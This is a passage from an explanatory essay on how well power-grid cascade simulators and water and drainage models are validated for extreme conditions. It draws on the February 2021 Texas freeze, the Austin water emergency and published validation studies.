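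A shared design may also be the common cause. Power Magazine attributes the joint disconnection of data centres to developers copying reference designs from one campus to the next. In its view, no individual setting was wrong, but identical settings made separate sites respond in the same way.

### Texas, February 2021

The most destructive recent example combines cold with cross-sector coupling, the dependence of one infrastructure on another. Gas-fired power plants need gas, and many gas wells and processing plants need electricity. On most days there is enough of both, so neither dependence has a visible effect.

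*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC, reports that peak gas production in Texas fell by 22% during a cold spell in 2011 and by 70% in 2021. In a hypothetical example, a 500 MW plant has enough gas to generate 800 MW. If its gas supply falls by 22%, it still has enough for 624 MW and can deliver its full 500 MW. If the supply falls by 70%, it can deliver only 240 MW, though real shortages do not affect everyone equally. The gas supply is another dormant term, which limits output only when it falls below a threshold that lies outside the power grid.

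ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, had expected to have 49.8% more capacity that winter than its forecast of peak demand. Its seasonal assessment allowed for 8,616 MW of maintenance and forced outages, based on averages from the previous three winters. The assessment didn't include a scenario that combined low wind, extreme demand and plant outages. Such a scenario would have shown ERCOT 3,927 MW short of what it needed for demand and reserves.

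Gas wells began to fail around 7 February, as the water that comes up with the gas froze. Some producers shut wells in advance to protect them, and icy roads kept crews from hauling fluids away or making repairs. On 15 February, the temperature in Austin fell to about −14°C. In all, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start.

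The losses at each stage had different causes. The table uses the inquiry's figures, except for the gas production row, which comes from FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*. The first row counts incidents, and the other two divide up the volume of gas lost.

| What was lost | Freezing and weather | Loss of electricity | Shortage of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
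| Generation | 44.2% | Not listed | 27.3% |
| Gas production | 43.3% | 21.5% | Does not apply |
| Gas processing | 13% | 18% | 61% |

Weather accounts for 58% of the lost gas production if we include wells that producers shut as a precaution and sites that crews could not reach. The inquiry also gives the share due to loss of electricity as 23.5% in one passage, so these figures are not exact. A further 21% of the generation incidents were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as it got colder.

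At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect the first 1,000 MW of customers. Generators kept failing and the frequency kept falling. Once it fell below the trip level, operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW more generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. The frequency recovered after more than four minutes. An otherwise accurate simulation that put the recovery five minutes later might have ended in total collapse.

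By seven that evening, utilities had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand. For more than two days, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, nearly half its record winter peak demand. This is about four times the outages in its seasonal assessment, although the comparison is inexact because the 34,000 MW includes wind and solar plants. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages. Power cuts and burst pipes also lowered water pressure, and authorities told over 14 million people to boil their water.

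The disconnections made the gas shortage worse. Utilities had lists of critical customers to keep connected, such as hospitals, but most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey were not on them. ERCOT decides how much load to disconnect, and the utilities choose which circuits. ERCOT had not anticipated that its orders would cut off fuel to power plants on its own grid.

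This kind of feedback can be written as a simple sum. If every megawatt of disconnected demand indirectly costs the grid *k* megawatts of gas-fired generation, the operator has to disconnect more customers to make up for it, which costs more generation, and so on. An initial shortage *L* grows to

*L*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *L* / (1 − *k*), for *k* below 1.

A shortage of 10,000 MW grows to about 11,100 MW if *k* = 0.1 and doubles if *k* = 0.5. Records of normal operation contain no information about *k*, because operators aren't disconnecting anyone then.

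FERC and NERC found evidence that this loop was secondary. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel supply problems, 60% had already had one by 14 February, before ERCOT disconnected anyone. Loss of electricity accounted for 21.6% of the lost gas production on the worst day and 18.1% in the 24 hours from the morning of 14 February. Most of those 24 hours came before the disconnections, so storm damage to power lines must have caused much of the power loss. The exact contribution of the disconnections is unknown because they coincided with the storm damage.

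The simpler dependence of power plants on gas did more harm, and planners had assumed that the gas would be available. Many plants buy gas or pipeline space on interruptible contracts, which work well as long as there is gas to spare. Only 29% of the affected units had firm contracts for both gas and pipeline space, yet planners counted plants without firm contracts at full capacity when they calculated winter reserves. In the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool, planners expected about 30,000 MW from gas, but at the worst moment fuel problems had made more than half of it unavailable.

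### Few records, and the grid keeps changing

Texas doesn't freeze every year, so planners had less data for estimating all of this. FERC and NERC count four cold spells in ten years that endangered the grid in some part of the country. Unplanned generation losses in 2021 were more than four times those of 2011, so a planner who had treated the worst event then on record as the worst case would have greatly underestimated them.

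Demand was also higher than forecast. ERCOT's estimate for an extreme winter, meant to have a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded, was 14.3% too low. According to the inquiry, this was because the historical data included many mild winters and very few cold ones. In severe cold, electric resistance heaters switch on and demand climbs much faster as the temperature falls. This is the same kind of bend as the one at *x* = 100, and most of ERCOT's data came from the milder side of it.

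A short record can also be misleadingly reassuring. After 2011, ERCOT inspected plants for winter readiness, and less generation was lost to frozen instruments in later cold spells. The inspections may well have helped, but those spells were also milder, and in 2021 freezing was again the largest cause of outages.

Measurements tend to be worst when the system is under stress, which is when engineers need them most. In Texas, water froze in the thin pipes that carry pressure to a plant's sensors, and a false reading tripped a coal unit that was producing 577 MW. Gas companies report production in daily totals, with each day starting at 9 a.m., so the inquiry could not separate losses just before the first disconnections at 1:20 a.m. from those just after. The Iberian record had similar gaps. Even when good data exist, owners rarely release the complete record of a cascade, according to Bialek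 and colleagues, which means few simulators can be compared with one.

Equipment often changes between extreme events, so failure rates measured in one may not apply to the next. After the February 2021 freeze, Texas regulators ordered power plants to protect critical components against the cold by December of that year. If the owners complied, the failure rates from February no longer describe those plants, and nobody will know the new rates until it freezes that hard again.

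### Where the error need not grow

Some of a simulator's calculations do not get worse in an emergency, because the physical laws still hold. During the same freeze, MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, identified the loss of one 345 kV line as a threat to the wider grid minutes before the line failed. MISO then confirmed that the grid was over a critical limit, cut the power it was sending to the Southwest Power Pool, and resolved the problem. The inquiry does not give the difference between the calculated and actual flows, but the calculation correctly identified the danger when a great deal of equipment was already out of service.

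That defence applies to the full equations. For speed, many studies instead use a linear approximation that ignores losses and assumes normal voltages everywhere. It works well under ordinary conditions but becomes less accurate as voltages sag.

A second objection is that engineers can learn how emergency equipment behaves without an emergency. A manufacturer can inject a current into a relay on a bench and see when it trips. This kind of knowledge was sometimes correct in Texas and its neighbours. A 230 MW wind farm shut down as designed when the temperature dropped below its turbines' limit of 5°F (−15°C), and a modeller who had read the specification would have predicted it.

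About 81% of the freezing outages happened at temperatures above the design limit that the owner had stated for the unit, so in most cases the specification was wrong or at least incomplete. According to the inquiry, the stated limits may not account for wind, which strips heat from exposed pipes, or for freezing rain and snow. Switching to a backup fuel was also unreliable under ERCOT, where twelve of the fourteen units that tried it either failed to switch or broke down afterwards, in some cases because they had never run on the other fuel. In the Southwest Power Pool, however, 37 of 38 units switched successfully. Knowing that a plant has a backup system is therefore not enough to predict whether the backup will work.

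Even devices that work may not have the effect a model assumes. ERCOT reserves at least 25% of demand for automatic disconnection if the frequency plunges. By 15 February, operators had to disconnect so many customers by hand that they cut off some of these reserved circuits too. The relays on those circuits presumably still worked, but they had no load left to shed. A simulator that started with the full 25% would have overestimated how much load the relays could still shed.

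One objection is that large disturbances reveal more about a system than small ones. In the example with *b*, if each reading has an error of 5, a reading at *x* = 101 leaves *b* uncertain by 5, which is nearly useless, while a reading at *x* = 120 leaves it uncertain by only 0.25. Similarly, in the grid from the first section, losing 500 MW made the frequency fall at 0.25 hertz per second. Losing 20 MW would make it fall at 0.01 hertz per second, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The trip of a large power station therefore gives engineers a better estimate of how much energy is stored in the rotating machines.

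So the error should be largest the first time a network enters a new condition, and it can shrink afterwards if someone records what happened, corrects the model, and the equipment stays the same. The 1996 blackout did this for the direct-current line and the steam turbines. The mechanisms therefore predict different things for different quantities:

| Quantity | Error under stress | Why |
|---|---|---|
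| Flows, once it is known which lines and plants are out | Need not grow | The full equations still hold |
| How fast the frequency starts to fall after a known loss | Need not grow | It depends mainly on stored rotation, which large events reveal well |
| How far the frequency falls | Should grow | Plants reach limits, and some trip |
| Local voltage | Should grow | Generators run out of reactive power, and customers' equipment reacts |
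| Which equipment trips, and in what order | Should grow most | Small errors decide the outcome near a threshold |
| How much generation and fuel is available | Should grow, unless the study includes weather and fuel supply | Common causes and slack couplings |

The first two rows depend on the right list of outages. Engineers supply that list when they replay a blackout, but a controller operating during one has to rely on the simulator's prediction of what will trip next. If that prediction is wrong, the flows will be wrong too, even though the program calculates them correctly from the outages it was given.

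## Can simulations of cascading failure be validated?

Predictions of which component will trip next are the hardest for engineers to check. In 2016, when utilities were already using cascade simulators to make large investment decisions, Bialek and colleagues reviewed the problem and described five kinds of check.

Engineers can check whether each of a simulator's assumptions suits the question. A model of overloads has to calculate power flows, for example, because a map of which lines connect doesn't determine how much power each one carries. Simulating every known mechanism in full detail would take too much computing, so engineers can use sensitivity analysis to decide where to spend the effort. If doubling the assumed chance of a relay fault hardly changes the expected loss of supply, they can leave that number rough. Many cascade simulators use random draws, so engineers can also repeat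 the runs to see whether the conclusion stays the same. Or they can give two simulators the same initial outages and compare the results.

None of the last three checks requires a measurement from a real grid. A simulator whose relay settings are all 10% too high can still produce the same result on every run and match another simulator that uses the same settings. The remaining check, comparison with real cascades, can expose that error even if nobody has questioned the settings.

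### Matching a single blackout

Bialek and colleagues consider it too strict to require that a simulation match a real blackout trip by trip, because even a good simulator can get the sequence wrong when flows are close to relay settings. They suggest that experienced engineers could instead judge whether a simulated cascade is plausible. This takes little effort, but the engineers' experience comes from past blackouts. Before April 2025, many of them might have rejected a simulated European cascade that spread through high voltage.

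An exact match is also not enough to validate a simulator for other conditions. To reproduce a blackout, engineers usually have to tune the thresholds until the right equipment trips. Suppose the line from A to B in the triangle of substations tripped while carrying 300 MW. A relay setting of either 210 MW or 290 MW would reproduce this, but if the line later carried 250 MW, the simulator would predict a trip with the first setting and no trip with the second.

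Bialek and colleagues were therefore unsure whether tuning a simulator to one cascade would improve decisions about others. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) still called this an open question six years later.

### Comparing many cascades at once

The statistical alternative is to run the simulator from many starting conditions, with many initial faults, and compare the resulting set of cascades with the historical record. NERC has published data on North American blackouts since 1984, including about 13 blackouts a year above roughly 300 MW.

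Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are much more common than conventional risk calculations predict. Researchers often describe the tail with a power law, in which the chance that a blackout is larger than *s* is

P(size > *s*) = (*s* / *s*₀)^(−*a*), for *s* above a minimum *s*₀.

If *a* = 1, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer. Suppose there are 13 blackouts a year between 300 and 30,000 MW, with an average size of about 1,400 MW. Under this power law, one larger than 10,000 MW happens about every four years. If sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, it would happen about every 540 years. *Risk Assessment of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Bell and colleagues, 2012) lists studies that found power-law tails in data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

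Another useful statistic is propagation. Researchers group line outages into generations by when they occurred, then divide the number in each generation by the number in the one before. If 100 initial outages lead to 20 more, propagation is 0.2. In records from the Bonneville Power Administration, propagation rises as a cascade continues and then seems to level off. A simulator with constant propagation would therefore be wrong about long cascades even if its average propagation was right.

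A mismatch between simulated and observed distributions is more informative than a match, because different mechanisms can produce similar distributions. Bialek and colleagues hold that a tool can't be valid for long cascades if it fails to produce a heavy tail, but they treat a good match only as a positive sign.

Comparing where cascades spread would be a harder test. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) explains why few people attempt it. One line in the outage records may be several sections in the network model, and an early effort to match the two automatically with North American data ran into substantial difficulties.

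### A model fitted to the western grid

*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most thorough statistical validations. OPA is a steady-state cascade model that also simulates how a grid evolves over decades.

On each simulated day, OPA disconnects each line with a small probability. It then adjusts generation to supply as much demand as possible within the limits. Each overloaded line trips with a fixed probability, *p*₁, and the model repeats the calculation until no more lines trip. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and the model adds generation when the reserve margin gets too small. After every blackout, it raises the capacity of the lines involved by 7% to represent engineers strengthening the parts of the grid that failed.

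The comparison used NERC's blackout data and 8,864 line outages from one western utility over ten years. Carreras and colleagues had to assume that this utility was representative of the whole western grid. They fitted the parameters on a simplified network of 1,553 nodes, simulating 200,000 days, and then moved to more detailed networks, scaling *p*₁ so that its product with the number of lines stayed constant.

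| Network model | Lines | Lines in tree-like parts | Chance that an overloaded line trips | Match with the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,553 nodes | 2,114 | 11% | 3.0% | Good, after fitting |
| 2,504 nodes | 3,345 | 19% | 1.9% | Good, using the scaling rule |
| 19,402 nodes | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28% | Poor |
| 19,402 nodes, adjusted | 22,113 | 56% | 0.28%, but 0.028% in tree-like parts | Very good |

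The failure on the largest network shows that the test can reject a model. Carreras and colleagues traced the problem to branches that connect to the rest of the grid at only one point. When they replaced these with single nodes, the model matched the records again. They then restored the branches and made overloaded lines there ten times less likely to trip. They lowered the probability because an outage on such a branch always cuts off customers and so always triggers an upgrade in OPA. But they chose the value by adjusting it until the output fitted the data, so the final match is largely the result of calibration.

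The success on the 2,504-node network is better evidence, because the scaling rule set *p*₁ there. But it is not an independent test, because both networks represent the same grid and Carreras and colleagues compared both with the same records.

The values of *p*₁ also show that the model does not closely represent individual pieces of equipment. An overloaded line has a 3% chance of tripping in one model of the western grid and 0.28% in another. Some of this difference is legitimate, because a detailed model divides long lines into sections. But an engineer couldn't find *p*₁ by testing a relay. Carreras and colleagues call it a poorly determined physical parameter that combines several factors, and found more than one set of parameters that fitted the data reasonably well.

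OPA also uses the linear power-flow approximation, so it could not have produced Iberia's cascade of overvoltage trips. A model can therefore match the historical distribution of blackout sizes while leaving out one of the ways blackouts spread.

None of this is a serious objection to OPA's intended use, which is to estimate how upgrades affect blackout risk over decades. For that purpose, the long-run distribution is the right thing to match. Carreras and colleagues say explicitly that their calculations do not address the short-term risk of a fixed grid, but an emergency controller has to act on the grid in its current state.

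### Two simulators on the same grid

Close agreement between cascade simulators would make the shortage of real data a little less worrying. Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, compared a steady-state simulator with a dynamic one on a standard 120-line test grid that was initially N-1 secure. He simulated all 7,140 possible double line outages and an equal number of randomly chosen triple outages.

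He measured agreement by dividing the number of later outages that both simulators produced by the number that at least one produced. If one simulator trips lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other trips 2, 3 and 4, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5. The average over 103 cascades was 0.27. It was 0.56 for cascades that began with two outages and 0.17, or about one shared outage in six, for those that began with three.

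This is poor agreement, given that the two programs share a code base and Cotilla-Sanchez had made their overload protection as similar as possible. Independently written simulators might well disagree more.

The two simulators' results matched much better on which lines matter most. The ten lines that most often started cascades in the steady-state simulator were all among the top thirteen in the dynamic one. Four of the five lines that most often failed later were the same in both. The distributions of blackout size were similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones. A planner could use either program to decide which lines to reinforce and reach roughly the same decision, but an emergency controller would often get different predictions of what will trip next, especially after three initial outages.

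Bialek and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Italy, where researchers compared a steady-state cascade simulator with a detailed dynamic model of the national transmission grid. The two matched well early in the cascades, when slow overloads dominated, but poorly later. Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, found discrepancies even among steady-state tools applied to the same test grid, and concluded that an engineer's choice of tool can affect the recommendations.

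The 2016 review had reached much the same conclusion, that the tools produced plausible cascades but inconsistent results, and that nobody knew which mechanisms a model needed. This still seems broadly right. Researchers can now quantify the disagreement between tools, and they have tested OPA on a far larger network. But they are still working on one of the review's open questions, whether a series of steady-state calculations is adequate or dynamics are necessary. *Efficient Simulation of Cascading Outages Using an Energy Function-Embedded Quasi-Steady-State Model*, published in 2025, proposes a compromise that adds short dynamic simulations and a stability check to a steady-state model.

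### How much of the harm comes from the largest blackouts?

The size distribution is also relevant to the second part of the claim, that a controller's mistakes do the most harm in extreme conditions. Vaiman and colleagues conclude from NERC data for 1984 to 2006 that large blackouts, though infrequent, contribute significantly to total risk. Carreras and colleagues argue that large blackouts carry more risk than small ones.

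The answer is sensitive to the exponent *a*. The table uses illustrative exponents to show the share of all lost load that comes from blackouts above 3,000 MW, assuming blackout sizes follow a power law between 300 and 30,000 MW.

| Exponent *a* | Share of blackouts above 3,000 MW | Their share of all lost load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 6% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 24% |

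In every row, a small minority of blackouts causes a large part of the loss. Whether that part is more than half depends on whether *a* is above or below 1.

About 13 blackouts a year for 23 years gives a sample of roughly *n* = 300 for estimating *a*. The standard error is about *a*/√*n*, or 0.06 for *a* = 1. The 95% range for *a* is then about 0.9 to 1.1, which puts the share of lost load from the largest blackouts between 44% and 56%.

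That range is too narrow, because it assumes that the power law holds exactly and that no blackout can exceed 30,000 MW. No historical record can rule out a maximum of 100,000 MW, which would raise the share at *a* = 1 from 50% to 60%. Single events also matter a great deal. The August 1996 blackout interrupted 30,390 MW, about 7% of everything lost in 23 years under these assumptions.

Lost megawatts are also only a rough measure of harm. Vaiman and colleagues note that widespread disorder broke out during New York City's 1977 blackout, while residents endured the 2003 blackout fairly calmly. If harm grows somewhat faster than size, as size to the power 1.2, the largest blackouts' share of the harm at *a* = 1.2 rises from 39% to 50%.

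So the statistics roughly support the second part of the claim. They show that a few large events cause most of the harm from reported blackouts, but not how much of that harm a better decision would have prevented. They also leave out interruptions too small to report. The more direct argument is still that an emergency leaves little or no time to correct a wrong action. Vaiman and colleagues also make this argument, based on expert judgement rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute after the Iberian cascade, which took 24 seconds.

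### What changes when a new controller takes over

Even a perfect statistical match with the historical record would not show that a simulation is valid for testing a new controller. The record comes from a grid run by its existing operators and automation, and the new controller would replace some of what they do.

Suppose the records show that 3% of overloaded lines trip. In one model, an overloaded line has a 3% chance of tripping whatever anyone does. In another, it has a 30% chance if left alone, but operators relieve 90% of overloads in time, so 3% trip. Both models match the records. Suppose a new controller then leaves overloads alone because it has learned that they rarely lead to a trip. The first model predicts that 3% of overloaded lines will still trip, and the second predicts 30%. More years of data from before the new controller wouldn't help to choose between the models.

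A controller trained in the first model would learn to tolerate overloads, because they have almost no consequences there. If the second model is accurate, the controller will have learned to stop taking the actions that kept the trip rate low.

OPA has a version of this problem. It represents operators partly through the calculation that adjusts generation, but the fitted value of *p*₁ includes any other effect they have on whether an overloaded line trips. That is acceptable as long as operators keep behaving as they did when the utilities collected the data.

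Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, trained a controller that tries to stop cascades by disconnecting lines. In their simulator, the chance that an overloaded line trips rises from zero at its limit to 100% at 1.5 times the limit. In 1,000 simulated cascades on a 118-node test grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of lines lost but only slightly reduced the lost load.

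Zhou and colleagues suggest calibrating the simulator with historical outage data. This would make it more realistic, but a curve fitted to past trips would include the effect of operators relieving overloads. The records would also contain little about the controller's own action, disconnecting healthy lines, unless operators had often done this during cascades. Power-flow equations would give the flows after a disconnection, but not how plants and relays would respond to them.

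A simulator can avoid part of this problem by representing operators separately from equipment, so that engineers can replace the operators with the controller. Such a model may fit the blackout statistics no better than OPA and still be much more useful for testing a controller. To build it, engineers need to know how often operators intervened, which control-room logs may record, and what would have happened if they hadn't. For a slow overload, engineers can calculate how long the line would have taken to heat up and sag. But if the operators' action happened to keep a hidden relay fault dormant, there may be no record of the fault.

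## How well are water and drainage models tested in storms and supply failures?

Many water simulations leave out the fact that taps run dry when pressure is lost, which is a more basic omission than the grid operators' actions that cascade simulators can leave out. Engineers have to test drinking-water and storm-drain models separately, because drinking-water networks fail when they have too little water and storm drains fail when they have too much.

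### Customers who always get their water

EPANET's default method is demand-driven calculation. The engineer specifies how much water customers draw at each junction, and the program finds the pressures that would deliver it. The rule for each junction, set out in EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms*, a chapter of the program's manual, is

flow in − flow out − *D* = 0,

where the demand *D* stays the same however low the pressure falls. This produced the minus 40 metres in the first section's example of a town below a reservoir.

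The impossible answer is still a useful warning that the network can't supply that demand, but it doesn't show how much water customers would get. A learned controller scored on water delivered would get a perfect score in this simulation while the real town ran short of water.

EPANET now also offers pressure-driven calculation, in which the delivered flow depends on the pressure *P*:

delivered flow = *D* × √((*P* − *P*min) / (*P*req − *P*min)).

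Customers get no water at or below *P*min and their full demand at or above *P*req. The square root is the usual choice because flow through a simple opening is proportional to the square root of the pressure behind it.

In the reservoir example, let *q* be the flow as a multiple of ordinary demand. The pressure in metres is then *P* = 50 − 10*q*². Customers want three times ordinary demand, so if *P*min is 0 and *P*req is 20 metres, they draw *q* = 3√(*P*/20). Substituting this into the first equation gives *P* = 50 − 4.5*P*, so the pressure is 9.1 metres and the flow is about twice ordinary demand.

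The result depends on the required pressure, which the engineer has to choose:

| Method | Pressure at the town | Flow, in multiples of ordinary demand | Share of demand supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-driven | −40 m | 3 | 100% |
| Pressure-driven, *P*req = 20 m | 9.1 m | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pressure-driven, *P*req = 10 m | 5.0 m | 2.12 | 71% |
| Pressure-driven, *P*req = 0.1 m | 0.06 m | 2.24 | 75% |

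The last row uses the program's default settings, according to EPA's *Analyzing a Network*. The three pressure-driven flows are similar because the long pipe limits the flow, but the pressures differ more than a hundredfold. An engineer could therefore trust this model to estimate the total shortage but still have little idea whether a fire hose would work.

### Evidence for the pressure formula

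The formula dates from 1988. In 2013, *Pressure-Discharge Relations with Application to Head-Driven Simulation of Water Distribution Networks* noted that several such relations were in use but no laboratory or field study of their accuracy was available. It then compared them with measured flows from taps in a laboratory and in parts of a real network.

Some water use is volumetric, meaning that people take the same amount at low pressure but wait longer for it, as when filling a bucket. Earlier relations between pressure and water use assumed that half of all use was volumetric. In later fieldwork in the Iranian city of Oshnaviyeh, reported in *Field Examination of Volumetric and Pressure-Dependent Water Consumptions*, Shirzad and Rasoulinia (2020) estimated the share at about 13% and attributed the rest to uses that vary with pressure.

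*The effect of controlled pressure adjustment in an urban water distribution system* reports measurements at 44 homes over 25 weeks, while the pressure was deliberately raised and lowered. The change in median demand was about half the change in average pressure. If both are percentages, this is consistent with demand varying as the square root of pressure, for small changes. But homes varied widely, and about a quarter of the metered water was leaking on customers' properties. The adjustments were also modest and made to a working supply, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the supply fails.

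At very low pressure, the formula also misrepresents how water is shared among customers at the same junction, as Walski, Havard and colleagues (2019) describe in *Pressure‐dependent demand under pressure‐deficient conditions*. If the pressure in the street is 5 metres and *P*req is 20, the formula gives every customer at the junction half their demand. In reality, a tap six metres above the street gets nothing, while one in a basement may run quite well. *Developing a PDA Head–Outflow Relationship from a Microscale Analysis* (2024) still called for more research on how households respond and on the range of pressures in which engineers need this kind of calculation.

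### Networks that empty every day

The best evidence on how water networks empty and refill comes from places where the supply is intermittent. These networks routinely lose and regain supply, so researchers can measure both events without waiting for a disaster. Such networks serve one in five users of piped water, according to *Modeling Intermittent Water Supply in SWMM*.

EPANET assumes that pipes are full, so researchers have instead used the Storm Water Management Model (SWMM), a drainage program that can represent partly full pipes. Campisano, Gullotta and Modica (2018), in *Using EPA-SWMM to simulate intermittent water distribution systems*, checked SWMM against a filling test in a real Sicilian network. *Simulation of Intermittent Water Distribution Networks by EPA-SWMM* (2024) extended the comparison to the whole cycle of filling, distribution and emptying in a small municipality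 in southern Italy.

This is validation in extreme conditions, so it counts against the claim that nobody tests simulators there. But it may not transfer to a large city with a normally continuous supply. Households with an intermittent supply often have storage tanks, which they refill when the water returns, so demand during restoration follows a different pattern. The modelling methods also give conflicting results, and *Modeling Intermittent Water Supply in SWMM* found that other researchers could not reproduce most of the methods.

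Engineers have much less data for an ordinary calibration. *The Elusive Nature of Roughness* (2026) describes a 1,341-pipe model of part of the water network in Wrocław, Poland. Its calibration used 14 days of pressure readings but no hydrant flow tests, in which a crew opens a hydrant to force a large flow through the pipes.

The missing tests matter because friction is hard to measure at low flow. If a pipe normally loses 1 metre of pressure and the gauges are accurate to half a metre, the friction estimate could be off by 50%. At triple the flow, the predicted loss would be 9 metres, give or take 4.5. Opening a hydrant to double the flow would raise the measured loss to 4 metres and cut the possible error to about 12%.

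### Austin, February 2021

The freeze that cut off much of Texas's electricity also caused a water emergency in Austin. The city's three treatment plants serve more than a million people and have a combined capacity of 335 million gallons a day (about 1.3 billion litres), according to the University of Texas' *External Review of Austin Water Quality Events* (2023). But maintenance had reduced the available capacity to 190 million gallons a day. Austin Water's *Winter Storm Uri After Action Report* (2021) says this was more than adequate for a typical February, and that staff raised it to about 217 million during the storm.

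Demand was about 150 million gallons a day on 15 February. It reached an hourly peak of 260 million on the evening of the 16th, when parts of southwest Austin lost water, and 330 million on the 17th. That afternoon the Ullrich treatment plant lost both its electricity feeds, and it took about 11 hours to restore its capacity. By evening the utility had told all its customers to boil their water.

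An ordinary hydraulic model would have been wrong about several things at once:

| | Usual assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Follows the normal seasonal pattern | More than doubled as people dripped taps and pipes burst |
| Treatment | Plants produce what the engineer enters | Ullrich stopped when its power failed |
| Equipment | Valves and sensors work | Some froze |
| Layout | Pipes stay connected as drawn | Crews isolated large mains to get water to hospitals |
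| Customers | Stay connected | Crews made more than 1,500 emergency shut-offs |

Part of the extra demand came from customers dripping their taps to protect the pipes, as the utility had sensibly advised. The utility later had to ask them to conserve water. A demand curve fitted to earlier Februaries would not account for the effect of either message.

Leaks from burst pipes also respond to pressure differently from customer demand. In the pressure-driven formula, flow to customers stops rising once their demand is met, but leakage keeps increasing with the square root of the pressure, so raising the pressure from 10 to 40 metres doubles it. EPANET can represent leaks separately, but someone has to estimate their number and size. If an engineer treats them as ordinary demand, the model will underestimate how hard it is to refill the network, because it leaves out the extra water lost as the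 pressure recovers.

Austin Water found that its large mains could not carry enough water from the Davis plant to make up for the loss of the Ullrich plant. An engineer could still have found this bottleneck beforehand by using a hydraulic model to simulate the loss of Ullrich at double the normal demand. How much the mains can carry depends mainly on pipe sizes and pumps, which a utility knows fairly well.

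The utility had little reason to choose that case. Austin Monitor's *Before Uri, Austin Water didn't see winter weather as a threat* (2021) reports that several preparedness plans didn't mention extreme winter weather, and that earlier storms had done no significant damage. As with the power plants, the cold raised demand and disabled equipment at the same time.

Austin's review documents the emergency but doesn't replay it in a simulator. The field comparisons described above cover only taps, homes and small networks. None tests a model against a citywide failure as thoroughly as engineers tested grid models against the 1996 blackout in western North America. There is therefore less evidence for drinking water models than for grid models. The evidence is also harder to combine across cities, because each has its own pipes and valves, and a model that worked in one city may be badly calibrated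 for another.

### More time to act

Water systems have storage, which gives a controller much more time to respond than it would have on a power grid. The Iberian grid cascade took seconds, whereas in Austin about a day passed between the first water outages in the southwest and the citywide notice.

Storage also makes it simple to predict when a city will run out of water. The change in stored water is production minus demand, multiplied by time. Suppose a city has 100 million gallons of usable water in storage and produces 217 million gallons a day. If demand stays at 260 million gallons a day, the tanks run dry in about 56 hours. At 330 million, they last about 21 hours. The calculation doesn't require pipe roughness or a pressure formula. An operator can correct it every hour from the tank levels, so an error in the demand forecast need not grow unnoticed.

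This works only if the readings arrive. In Austin, the communications network kept working, but remote sensors froze, and Austin Water found that entering data by hand had delayed information and decisions. A slow system can also take a long time to recover. The utility lifted the last boil-water notices on 23 February, six days after it issued the citywide notice.

A pump that stops abruptly can send a pressure wave through a water network's pipes in seconds. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) simulates pump failures over 48 hours in 15-minute steps, using pressure-driven demand. This is a reasonable way to study how tanks empty, but it leaves out pressure waves. The study uses standard test networks with 9 and 92 junctions, and states that all its results come from simulation, not from observations of a utility.

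### Drains fitted to ordinary rain

A controller has much less time to act in a drainage system, because a small urban catchment can respond to rain within minutes. Drainage models also depend more on extrapolation, because a utility may record dozens of ordinary storms in a few years but none severe enough to flood the streets.

In an ordinary storm, water flows by gravity through partly full drainage pipes. In a severe storm the pipes surcharge, which means they fill completely and the water comes under pressure. Water then backs up through manholes and flows along streets, where kerbs and driveways determine its path. A model that contains only the pipes cannot calculate this street flow. A model may also treat a grate as clear when leaves have blocked it, an error that makes little difference until the rain is heavy.

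Gauge readings can also mislead engineers. Suppose a sewer can carry 200 litres per second and a storm produces 300. The extra 100 runs down the street past the gauge, which records a peak of 200. An engineer who assumes that the gauge measured all the runoff will reduce the modelled runoff by a third to match. The model will then fit the record very well but underestimate the next flood.

Small storms can leave a drainage model untested for most of a catchment, even where no pipe overflows. Broekhuizen, Leonhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Event selection and two-stage approach for calibrating models*, studied 10.2 hectares of Luleå, Sweden, where only 12% of the area is paving that drains directly into the sewers. If 10 millimetres of rain falls and only that paving drains, the sewers receive about 120 cubic metres. If the ground is wet and half the rain on the remaining area also runs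 off, they receive about 570. Storms in which only the paving drains can't be used to determine how much rain the grass can absorb.

### The differential split-sample test

Hydrologists have had a good way to test models for unfamiliar conditions since the 1980s. In an ordinary split-sample test, they fit a model to one part of the record and check it on another. If the two parts are similar, this shows only that the model works in familiar conditions. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a differential split-sample test, in which the two parts differ in the way that matters for the model's intended use. For example, someone who wants to use a model in a wetter climate fits it to dry years and tests it on wet ones.

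An engineer would fit a drainage model to storms whose runoff stays in the pipes and test it on storms that overflow them. The same test would work for grids, with mild disturbances for fitting and severe ones for testing.

The test needs at least one recorded extreme event, which engineers often lack. It also requires leaving the most informative storms out of the calibration, although an engineer can refit the model to all the data after the test. Klemeš called passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition for an adequate model.

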